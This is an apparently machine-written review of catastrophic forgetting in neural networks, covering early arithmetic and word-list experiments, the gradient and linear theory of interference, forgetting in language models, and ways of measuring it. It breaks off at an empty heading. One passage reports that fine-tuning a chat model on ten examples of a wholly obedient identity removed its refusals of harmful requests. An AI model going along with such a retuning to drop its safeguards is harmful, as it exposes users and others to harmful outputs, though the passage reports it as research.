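# Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks, and When Forgetting Is Useful

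## Training on one task after another, and the discovery of catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is a rapid and drastic loss of performance on earlier tasks when an artificial neural network trains on a later one. Psychologists first measured it at the end of the 1980s, in small networks that they hoped to use as models of human memory. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the problem into the larger, deep networks of recent years. It also reports that companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically on all their data, because training on new data alone does not work.

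### Weights, loss and the order of the data

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that multiplies the signal passing along it. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends on a result. The network stores what it has learned in these weights, and each weight affects its answers to many different questions.

Training needs a measure of the network's mistakes. This is the loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are far from the desired ones and close to zero when they match. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew a little while the others stayed put. A gradient step changes every weight at once, by a small amount, in the direction that lowers the loss:

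new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the size of the step, and gradient descent repeats this step, often many thousands of times. The slope comes only from the examples in the current batch, so examples from earlier in training don't affect it unless someone puts them back in.

A task is a dataset and an objective that a network trains on for a period of time. For example, the dataset might be images of handwritten digits, and the objective might be to name the digit in each image. Joint training mixes the data from all tasks, while sequential training trains the network on one task at a time, without the data from earlier tasks.

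Engineers normally shuffle their training data, which hides forgetting. A training step that improves the network's answer on one example may well worsen its answer on another, but in shuffled data the second example soon comes up again and a later step repairs the damage. Over many passes, changes that suit only one example tend to cancel out, while changes that suit many examples add up. If the examples arrive in blocks instead, the network stops seeing a block's examples when the block ends, so later steps no longer repair the damage. Most training schemes of the 1980s drew examples at random from the whole set, so a researcher could know that new learning disturbs old learning without ever seeing how much.

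Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave a reason to expect the disturbance to be mild. They described networks in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit belongs to the patterns of many items. To store a new item without wiping out the old ones, they proposed changing a very large number of weights very slightly. The changes all help the new item, so their effects on it add up. For an unrelated item, some changes help and others hinder, so "they will mainly cancel out".

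The argument covers only unrelated items. Hinton and colleagues expected changes to carry over between similar items, and they counted this as a strength. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate that gorillas like onions also goes up, because the two animals have similar patterns of activity. Giving every item a pattern orthogonal to all the others would prevent all interference, because a change made for one item would have no effect on the rest. But the network would then no longer generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas.

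### The addition experiment

McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, tested what happens when the training data come in blocks. ("Connectionist" was then the usual word for neural network models of the mind.) Their network learned simple arithmetic and had 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units. Twelve input units coded the first digit of a sum, another twelve coded the second, and the remaining four coded the operation. Each digit switched on three of its twelve units, and neighbouring digits shared two of those three. The sums therefore overlapped, unlike the unrelated items for which the cancelling argument was made. For example, 1+3 and 2+3 share the plus sign and the 3, and the codes for 1 and 2 are similar.

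When McCloskey and Cohen drew addition problems at random from the full set, the network learned them all. They then trained it on only the "ones", sums in which one of the two numbers is 1, until it made no errors, and then on the "twos". According to *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989), accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after a second.

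Hetherington and Seidenberg built the same network and found the same collapse in performance. They used sixteen ones addition problems and sixteen twos problems, with no problem in both sets, and counted an output as correct if it was closer to the right answer than to any other possible answer. Averaged over five runs, the number of ones problems the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five passes.

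They disputed its importance, arguing that no child drills the ones to perfection and then never meets them again, since exercise sheets mix old sums with new. So they let the sets overlap in five stages of ten passes each, starting with only the ones, then adding some twos, and so on up to the fives. The ones dropped out after the fourth stage, and training continued without them. Thirty-five passes after it was last trained on the ones, and after 2,730 presentations of other sums, the network still answered 11.8 of the 13 ones correctly on average, or 91%.

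This limits what McCloskey and Cohen had shown, but the remedy changes only the training data. The learning rule is the same, and performance on the old sums still collapses if training drops them when the new ones are introduced. Researchers now use the term replay for mixing old data into the training on a new task. The old data can be stored examples or substitutes generated by a model.

### Why the forgetting is "catastrophic"

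The argument from the schoolroom does not apply to McCloskey and Cohen's other main experiment, because the people they compared the network with had also learned in strict blocks. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood asked volunteers to memorise two lists of word pairs. McLaren (1993) describes the design in *APECS*. The first list had eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable with an adjective (such as "dax" with "regal"), and the volunteers studied it until they made no mistakes. The second list paired the same syllables with new adjectives, and they studied it until they were more than 90% correct. They could still recall about half of the first list when tested on it again. Control groups suggested that time alone did not explain the loss.

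McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same job. Its input included both the syllable and the list, so it had enough information to distinguish "dax, first list" from "dax, second list". After training on the second list, it answered "dax, first list" with the second list's adjective and showed no sign of having learned the first list's. Even minimal training on the second list destroyed nearly all of the first, before the network had got anything on the second list right. Changing how the words were coded made no difference, but a network that alternated between the two lists could reach 100% on both, which suggests that a lack of room in the weights did not cause the forgetting.

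Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found much the same thing with a different kind of test. In a recognition experiment, people study items one after another and later try to tell the studied items from new ones. Ratcliff tested several multilayer networks with this procedure and found two faults. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Further learning also did not steadily improve their ability to tell old items from new, and sometimes made it worse. The second fault may be the bigger problem for psychology, since one would expect extra study to help. Hetherington and Seidenberg, who knew Ratcliff's work from an early manuscript, granted that recognition experiments present items in strict sequence and that none of Ratcliff's models behaved like people.

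McCloskey and Cohen called the networks' forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than human forgetting, as van de Ven and colleagues recount in their 2024 review. Researchers had expected some interference, and people show it too, but people forget an old list gradually and keep a good part of it. Later usage drops the comparison with people and applies the term to any rapid, drastic loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on a later one.

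### Stability and plasticity

Freezing a network's weights stops it from forgetting but also prevents it from learning anything new. Stability is the ability to keep what was learned, plasticity is the ability to learn something new, and measures that improve stability often reduce plasticity. This trade-off is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, which van de Ven and colleagues credit to a 1982 work by Grossberg. They illustrate it with two extreme networks. A wholly plastic network scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, while a wholly rigid one scores 100% and then 0%. Both average 50%, so the average score doesn't distinguish a network that forgets everything from one that learns nothing new. Plasticity can also decline by itself, as some networks become worse at learning new tasks after long training on a series of them. This loss of plasticity is a different problem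 from forgetting.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it changes only when the network's most probable answer changes. The KL divergence is a finer measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of *Q* from *P*, written KL(*P*‖*Q*), is the sum over all outcomes *x* of *P*(*x*) log[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]. Each term is weighted by *P*, so the result depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose a model gives two possible answers a probability of 50% each, and after further training gives them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 if the old distribution comes first, and 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 if the new one does.

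### Three ways to test the same network

How much a network seems to have forgotten depends heavily on what it has to do in the test. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, show this with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They split the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. A network trains on zeros and ones, for example, then on twos and threes, and so on. After the last task, the network can be tested with three different questions about a new image.

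In task-incremental learning, the network receives each image along with the task it belongs to. If the image shows a 2, the network only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers are the same in every task, for instance "even" or "odd". The network is not given the task and does not need to identify it, as long as it gets the parity right. In class-incremental learning, the network must identify the digit out of all ten without being given the task. This includes distinguishing a 1 from a 2, although the two never appeared in the same task.

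The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks after training on the last one. The replay in the last column used a stored set of 100 of the roughly 6,000 images of each digit.

| Setting | What the network must decide | Sequential training | Joint training | Sequential training with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which of two digits, task known | 84.3% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
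| Domain-incremental | Even or odd, task unknown | 60.1% | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| Class-incremental | Which of ten digits | 19.9% | 98.2% | 88.8% |

Guessing would score about 50% in the first two settings and 10% in the third, so 60.1% for parity is a poor result. The 19.9% is almost exactly what a network would score if it recognised only the two digits it was trained on last. The three settings are about equally easy under joint training.

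Task-incremental scores need careful interpretation because training a separate small network for each task rules out forgetting in that setting. Van de Ven and colleagues gave each task its own output units, and when they also tried separate networks, they reached 99.6% without using more weights in total. They see the real challenge in this setting as making what the network learns on one task useful for the others. A method that does very well here may also do almost nothing in the class-incremental setting, so a claim that it "prevents forgetting" means little without saying which of the three tests it passed. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored 99.1% when the task was known and 20.6% when the network had to choose among all ten digits.

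In these experiments, joint and sequential training used the same number of gradient steps and differed only in the order of the images. Why does the order affect the weights so much? Protecting old tasks requires stored data, extra computation or limits on how freely the network can learn, so should we always try to prevent forgetting?

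## How gradient descent overwrites earlier learning

The order of the data matters because each gradient step follows only the slopes of the current task's loss. The same step also changes the loss on every other task, and calculus gives the size of that change. Let *a* be the gradient of the loss on task A, meaning the list of that loss's slopes, one per weight, and let *b* be the gradient for task B. A step on B with learning rate η changes the weights by −η*b*. If the step is small, then

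change in the loss on A ≈ −η (*a* · *b*)

The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and training on B then improves A as well. It is negative when they oppose each other, and training on B then makes A worse. It is zero when they are perpendicular, and a small step on B then leaves A almost unchanged. Hinton and colleagues argued that changes for unrelated items mainly cancel, which in effect means that this sum is close to zero. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) extends the point to sequences of tasks, with an upper limit on forgetting that falls as the gradients of earlier and later tasks become better aligned.

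### Two weights and two tasks

A model with two weights can illustrate this overwriting. It multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A consists of one example, with input (1,1) and target 2. At weights of (0,0), the slope of the loss is −2 for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally until they reach (1,1), where the model's answer is 2. Task B has input (1,0) and target 0. Its loss depends only on the first weight, so training on B lowers that weight to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model now answers B correctly, but its answer on A has dropped from 2 to 1.

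Weights of (0,2) solve both tasks, and joint training finds them. In sequential training, the second weight stays at 1 because B's loss doesn't change with that weight, and A's loss, which would increase it, is no longer used.

Training on B raises the loss on A slowly at first. The model has just solved A, so A's gradient is zero, and so is its dot product with B's gradient. Halfway through, at (0.5,1), A's gradient is (−0.5,−0.5) and B's is (0.5,0). Their dot product is −0.25, so a step on B with a learning rate of 0.1 should raise the loss on A by about 0.025, and the actual rise is 0.026.

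The small difference comes from curvature, which the first formula ignores. Near the minimum of A's loss the slopes vanish and curvature is all that remains. If Δ is the total change in the weights since training on A ended, then

change in the loss on A ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that measure how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. For task A all four entries are 1, and the formula reduces to half the square of the sum of the two weight changes. The formula is exact in this example because the loss is quadratic, but in a deep network it is an approximation that worsens as the weights move further from the point where H was computed.

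| Change in the weights from (1,1) | Length of the change | Rise in the loss on A |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), the result of training on B | 1 | 0.5 |
| (−1, +1), which leads to (0,2) | 1.41 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.41 | 2 |

Moving the weights to (0,2) takes them farther than training on B does, yet it does no damage. A move of the same length in another direction does four times as much damage as training on B. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor guide to forgetting unless the direction is also known, which is why penalties that protect important weights rely on estimates of H.

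Training on a third task with the input (1,−1) would not have affected performance on A, whatever the new target. Each gradient step would raise one weight by as much as it lowered the other, so their sum, which is the output on A, would stay at 2. With a target of 4, for instance, the weights would move from (1,1) to (3,−1).

Training on A again moves the weights from (0,1) to (0.5,1.5). Training on B then moves them to (0,1.5), where the answer on A is 1.5. Another round of A and then B raises that answer to 1.75. The error on A halves each round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the weights approach (0,2). Shuffled data work the same way, but the tasks alternate much faster.

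### Longer sequences of tasks

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out the general theory for linear models in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* They assume that the model has more weights than any one task can determine, so each task has infinitely many perfect solutions, and that at least one setting of the weights solves all the tasks at once. Gradient descent, run until the loss stops falling, ends at the perfect solution nearest to its starting point. It therefore projects the weights onto the new task's set of solutions, just as training on B moved (1,1) straight to the line where the first weight is 0.

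Such a projection never moves the weights further from a solution that all the tasks share. In the example, the distance to (0,2) shrinks from 2 to 1.41 after training on A and to 1 after training on B. Training on B therefore brings the weights closer to solving both tasks, while making the model's answer on A worse.

The error halves each round because the inputs (1,1) and (1,0) are 45° apart, and each round multiplies the error by the squared cosine of that angle, which is ½. For two tasks that alternate over *k* stretches of training and are separated by a single angle θ, Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting is at most ½(cos²θ)ᵏ⁻¹(1 − cos²θ), with the data and the joint solution scaled to a length of at most one. This bound is largest at 45° after one pass through both tasks, as in the example, and at about 13° after ten passes. Tasks at a very small angle interfere little at first,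 but training on them also moves the weights towards the joint solution very slowly.

In longer sequences where each task comes up only once, training can erase almost everything learned earlier. Evron and colleagues built such a sequence. Its neighbouring tasks are so similar that each one barely moves the weights towards the joint solution, and its last task is almost at right angles to most of the earlier ones.

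A random order rules this out on average if the sequence is long enough. The 2022 limit for random orders grew with the number of weights, so it was of little use for very large models. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed that dependence and proved that forgetting after *k* tasks shrinks at least as fast as 1/*k*^¼. They proved a similar result for random orders in which no task repeats. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved both rates to 1/√*k*.

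The best possible rate for tasks drawn at random, with repeats, is 1/*k*. Dereziński and Dong (2026) established this in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* for the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure that solves a system of equations by satisfying one equation at a time. Training a linear model on a series of one-example tasks is the same calculation. The AI model Gemini Deep Think suggested a link to another branch of mathematics, and ChatGPT Pro then found the proof. In October 2026, Schliserman and Koren (2026) gave a simpler proof in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*. They showed that the expected average loss on the tasks seen so far is at most 10*D*²/*k*, where *D* is the initial distance from a joint solution and the loss on a task is half the squared distance from its solutions.

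That average can never exceed *D*²/2, and the new limit is lower than that only after twenty tasks, so it doesn't contradict the collapse that McCloskey and Cohen saw with two. The limit also assumes that a joint solution exists. As Evron and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, this excludes tasks that contradict each other, where forgetting the old one may be an advantage.

*Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) explains why a fixed cycle converges faster than random order when the equations are only weakly correlated. Another option is to make each task as different as possible from the last, so that each projection moves the weights further. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) reports that this converged faster than random order in experiments, including some on image classification.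 But it also constructs sets of tasks for which a single pass in such an order leaves a loss that never shrinks to zero, however long the sequence.

### Overlapping representations

In the linear model, interference depends on the overlap between inputs. A network with a hidden layer turns each input into a pattern of activity over its hidden units, and interference in the output weights depends on the overlap between these patterns. The gradient for an output weight is the output error multiplied by the activity of the hidden unit it comes from. If a hidden unit has zero activity for a new example, training on that example doesn't change the unit's outgoing weights. For two examples with a linear output, the dot product of their output-weight gradients equals the product of the two errors times the dot product of the two activity patterns.

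French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, explained catastrophic forgetting mainly by the overlap between patterns of activity. A look-up table has no overlap, so it avoids interference but cannot generalise, like the orthogonal patterns that Hinton and colleagues considered. French measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller activity for each unit and averaging over the units. For example, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3.

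To test the idea, French added a rule that slightly raises the activity of the most active hidden units during training and lowers that of the rest. A network with eight hidden units learned eleven associations and then one new one. French then counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn an old association. Ordinary training needed 330 cycles on average, compared with 81 when the rule raised one unit and 53 when it raised two. The benefit disappeared when the rule raised four or more units, and the overlap between patterns generally rose and fell with the relearning time. The test measures how fast an old answer can be relearned, so it doesn't show that the answer was retained. French also expected the narrower patterns to reduce the network's ability to generalise, but had not yet measured by how much.

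### Are similar tasks worse?

Overlap alone doesn't cause harm. If task B is simply task A again, the overlap is complete and nothing is lost. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, put the two conditions into one formula. They considered a network whose internal features stay fixed after the first task, so that only the output weights continue to learn. A training step on the second task then changes the output for an old example *x* by

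−η × the sum, over the new examples *x*′, of (feature overlap of *x* and *x*′) × (slope of the loss with respect to the output for *x*′)

The change is zero if the features don't overlap or if the network already answers the new examples correctly. Forgetting requires both overlapping features and errors on the new examples, so one would expect it to peak at intermediate similarity.

Ramasesh and colleagues ran experiments whose results at first seemed to contradict each other. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of vehicle apart forgot less when the second task also involved vehicles than when it involved animals. But a network that had first learned two animals and two vehicles together forgot more about the vehicles when the second task involved vehicles. The researchers' explanation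 is that training only on vehicles doesn't push a network to represent animals differently, so it represents cats and horses in a fairly similar way to trucks. The network forgot less when they added a third category of assorted other images to the first task, which made it more likely to separate new material from old.

They then varied the similarity directly by making the second task's images and labels a blend of the first task's data and data from a dissimilar task. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, derived the same peak for two-layer networks whose features do change during training. In their theory, each task is to copy the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network, and the angle between the teachers' input weights measures how similar the tasks are. They also found that similarity in the features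 and similarity in how the output combines them have different effects, so a single number can't fully describe how alike two tasks are.

This is one reason the literature disagrees about similarity. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) measures dissimilarity by the squared distance between the best weights for each task, and its upper limits on forgetting grow with that distance. This measure would be misleading in the two-weight example. The smallest weights that solve the harmless task with input (1,−1) and target 4 are (2,−2), which are further from (1,1) than B's smallest solution, (0,0).

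Evidence from larger collections of tasks is also mixed. *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Achille and colleagues, 2019) compared many sequences of image tasks and found that the final error rate rose with the total difficulty of the tasks, but was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the dissimilarity of neighbouring tasks. This evidence is indirect because final error reflects both forgetting and poor learning. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023), a master's thesis, found no significant effect of similarity by itself in small path-finding problems, though forgetting varied widely between trials. In several controlled settings where each task appears once, forgetting is greatest at intermediate similarity, but similarity alone is not enough to predict how much a network will forget.

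### Where the damage sits in deep networks

Training a deep network on a new task changes some layers more than others. Ramasesh and colleagues trained three types of image network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. The layers near the input responded to images in much the same way before and after the second task, while those near the output changed a lot. A large change can be harmless, so to test whether the later layers caused the forgetting, the researchers reset blocks of layers after the second task to their weights from the end of the first. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much more of the lost accuracy than resetting the same number nearest the input. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it.

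Each task in this experiment had its own output layer, which the resets did not change, so the damage they revealed was in the shared layers just below it. Part of this damage seems to arise at the start of the second task, when the new output layer still has random weights. Networks forgot less when that layer trained alone for a few passes before the rest of the network began training.

In language models, all tasks normally share one output layer. Earlier studies placed the forgetting in the attention layers, the lower layers or the feed-forward layers, mostly because they looked at which weights had changed the most. In *A Deafening Silence* (October 2026), Han, Song and Park instead froze one group of weights at a time throughout training and measured how much less the model forgot.

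A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates how likely each token is to come next. Each token has its own list of weights, called its output embedding. The rest of the network turns the preceding text into a vector, and the dot product of that vector with a token's output embedding is the token's score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

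Han and colleagues trained existing models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much their loss rose on English text and code. The table shows the freezing results for five models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. "Small gradients" are gradients with a typical size below one millionth, and the "body" is all of the model except the embeddings.

| Weights held at their old values | Share of forgetting removed |
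|---|---|
| Output embeddings with small gradients | 31.3% to 51.0% |
| Input embeddings with small gradients | −1.5% to 1.4% (four models) |
| Body weights with small gradients | −1.3% to 2.7% |
| As many body weights as output-embedding weights | 0.4% to 12.3% |

Freezing the output embeddings didn't hold back the learning of Korean. Freezing the body weights with larger gradients did, by 8.8% to 40.7%.

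This happens because some tokens are rare or absent in the new text. When a token is the correct next one, training pulls its output embedding towards the current context vector. It pushes every other token's embedding away, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. An English word that never appears in the Korean text is therefore only ever pushed away. Each push is tiny, and with plain gradient descent the embedding would hardly move.

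But the models trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately:

step = −learning rate × average gradient / (root of the average squared gradient + ε)

If the gradient for a weight always has the same sign and about the same size, the numerator and the root in Adam's update are almost equal. Their ratio is then close to one, so the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate at every step, however small the gradient is. The first-order formula for the loss on A still holds, except that it uses the dot product of A's gradient with Adam's step, which can be large even when B's gradient is small.

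The constant ε normally prevents division by zero and is set to 10⁻⁸. Han and colleagues raised it to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only, which cuts a typical weight's step there to less than a thousandth of its usual size. This change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, generally without reducing what they learned. The range excludes an eighth model, the smallest, which collapsed at its normal learning rate. In two of six runs with one of the seven models, the change removed little of the forgetting and the model learned less Korean.

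How much a model forgot depended strongly on the vocabulary of the new data. For the 410-million-parameter model, Han and colleagues counted how often a token in the old kinds of text was one that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. The share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. Anyone can make this count before training, but it only ranks datasets for a given model and doesn't predict how much the model will forget.

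Where forgetting occurs also depends on the training data. When three of the models were trained on English instructions, which contain little new vocabulary, the higher ε removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% to 45%, but it also reduced new learning by 4% to 15%, because the same weights store both old and new abilities. Even with Korean instructions, freezing the attention layers helped about as much as the higher ε in some models, so forgetting probably doesn't occur only in the output embeddings.

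Repairing the embeddings after training did little to reverse forgetting. In the Korean experiments, removing the movement that the absent tokens' embeddings shared recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting. Removing the rest of their movement made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse, which suggests that part of the change in these embeddings was compensating for the drift.

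## What counts as forgetting

The experiments described so far measured forgetting as a drop in accuracy or a rise in loss on old tasks. Performance can drop because the network has lost the information, or because it still holds the information but its output layer no longer turns it into the right answer. It can also drop because the right answer has changed. Definitions of forgetting differ in how they treat these cases.

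### Lower scores on old tasks

The usual measures start from a table of accuracies. Let R(*i*, *j*) be the accuracy on task *j* after training on tasks 1 to *i*, and let *T* be the number of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined backward transfer, the effect of later training on earlier tasks, as

backward transfer = average over the old tasks *j* of [R(*T*, *j*) − R(*j*, *j*)]

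This compares the final score on each old task with the score right after training on it. A large negative value is what they call catastrophic forgetting. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, start instead from the best score the network had on the task at any earlier stage:

average forgetting = average over the old tasks *j* of [highest earlier R(*i*, *j*) − R(*T*, *j*)]

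If accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and finally to 0.5, this formula gives a loss of 0.3. Backward transfer shows a loss of only 0.2 because it doesn't count the rise to 0.8.

In both formulas, an improvement on one task can cancel a decline on another. Suppose a network trains on three tasks and scores as follows.

| Accuracy on | After training on A | After training on B | After training on C |
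|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Task B | – | 90% | 70% |
| Task C | – | – | 85% |

The network gained 20 points on task A and lost 20 on task B, so backward transfer is zero. Average forgetting is 7.5 points, the mean of 20 for B and −5 for A, which ended five points above its earlier best. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) divides each loss by the earlier score and counts improvements as zero, which gives 11% for the same table.

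A network that learned little can also get a good value. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a separate small network on each of twenty tasks with rotated digits. Backward transfer was zero because the networks were separate, but average accuracy after one pass through the data was only 56%. A single larger network reached 83% on shuffled data. *MANGO* (2026) warns of the same problem with methods that tightly limit changes to the weights. To account for this, Chaudhry and colleagues also report intransigence, which is the accuracy that joint training on all the data so far would reach on the newest task, minus the accuracy that sequential training reached on it.

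Scores may also fall because the test becomes harder. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among more classes after each task, which can lower accuracy even if it has lost nothing it learned. *Memory-Efficient Semi-Supervised Continual Learning* (2021) points out that the usual forgetting score includes this drop.

Gains and losses cancel within a single test as well. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare individual answers. They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards. In multiple-choice tests, some of these flips are due to luck. If a model guesses at random among *k* options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the expected share of such flips is

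[(1 − accuracy before) / (*k* − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

The first factor is the share of questions that the model got right by guessing before the training. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after the training. It may still have changed 15% of its answers from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right, and the formula attributes 3 of the 15 points in each direction to guessing. The correction assumes that the guesses before and after are independent, so it subtracts too much if the model tends to repeat its guesses.

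Harmon and colleagues applied this count to nearly 30 combinations of language models and post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a specialist. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge but brought large gains in mathematics, and an overall average would have combined these losses and gains into one number.

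Models also gain and lose correct answers during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested copies of models saved at different stages and found that they answered up to 25% of the questions in a benchmark correctly at some stage but incorrectly at the end. Part of this is probably luck, since each saved copy is another chance to get a question right.

### Lost information or lost access

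In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured memory by how quickly a list could be relearned. If a list once took ten readings to learn and now takes four, the savings are 60%, even if the person could recite none of it beforehand. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this test to neural networks in 1989 and found that a network could fail on its old sums and still relearn them faster than it had first learned them. French's count of relearning cycles is the same kind of test.

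Deep networks show the effect as well. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained an image network on five classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and then on a long series of tasks with other classes and scrambled pixels. Accuracy on the first task collapsed, even when that task returned after every few others. But when the network trained on the first task for a single pass before each test, its accuracy declined only slowly over the series. If the task returned regularly, this relearned accuracy tended to rise. Scrambled images are unlikely to teach a network much about ordinary photographs, so the advantage probably came from the first task itself.

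Another method is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity while the network's weights stay fixed. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes each. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, but the accuracy of a probe on the last block of layers fell only from 61.6% right after the first task to 46.8% at the end. A new output layer trained on the first task's images, with the rest of the network frozen, reached 41.5%. Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure to access information at the output.

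Their results also suggest that a probe's accuracy can overstate how much a network remembers. A probe on the earliest block scored 64.5% after the first task and 66.7% after all ten. Training on the other nine tasks can't have added to the network's memory of the first, so some of the probe's accuracy must come from general features that help with any photographs. Probing a network trained only on those nine tasks would show how much.

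In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a test that separates memory from relearning. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university. A language model learned statements about 100,000 of them and then learned to answer questions about the same people. Next, it trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps.

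The researchers then fine-tuned the model for one pass on the old questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. This training could remind the model how to answer such questions but couldn't supply the facts being tested. The model scored nearly 100% when this training began within those 150 steps, and 96% when it began after the training on new people. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model still held the facts but no longer applied them to the task.

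The same pattern appeared in a safety test. Training a chat model on ten examples that gave it a new, wholly obedient identity cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%.

Preventing the loss was harder than reversing it. Freezing the model's lowest layers during training on the new people raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

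Recovery can even happen without any old data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on two sets of invented biographies. Set A drew its cities, employers and other answers from one half of the possible answers, and set B drew from the other half. The network then trained on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed before the network had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

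The collapse happens because questions about different people follow the same sentence patterns and so have similar internal representations. Training on the new facts pushes all of these representations, old and new, in a common direction that favours B's half of the answers. Palit and colleagues split the change in the output scores for each old fact *a* into two parts:

change for fact *a* = *c* + *v*ₐ

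Here *c* is the average change over all facts in A about the same attribute, and *v*ₐ is the remainder for each fact. Subtracting *c* from the scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which comes from *v*ₐ.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that keeps each representation at a fixed length. The common part can then grow only if the part that identifies the individual fact shrinks. At first this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once training has corrected those parts, the common part interferes with them, and gradient descent shrinks it again for both new and old facts.

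Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an existing language model with about a billion parameters, and its recall of old facts collapsed too. Recall recovered when the new facts were arbitrary facts about invented people, but not when they were about real products, where the kind of product is a clue to the manufacturer. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts that training on the products had hidden, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The test covered only one model, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

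So whether information counts as retained depends on how much help the test allows. Recall after removing one direction from an update, or after practice on questions about other people, is stronger evidence of retention because neither step supplies the facts being tested. Recall after retraining on the old facts themselves is weaker evidence, because enough retraining would teach a network facts it had never known.

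### Training a learner on its own predictions

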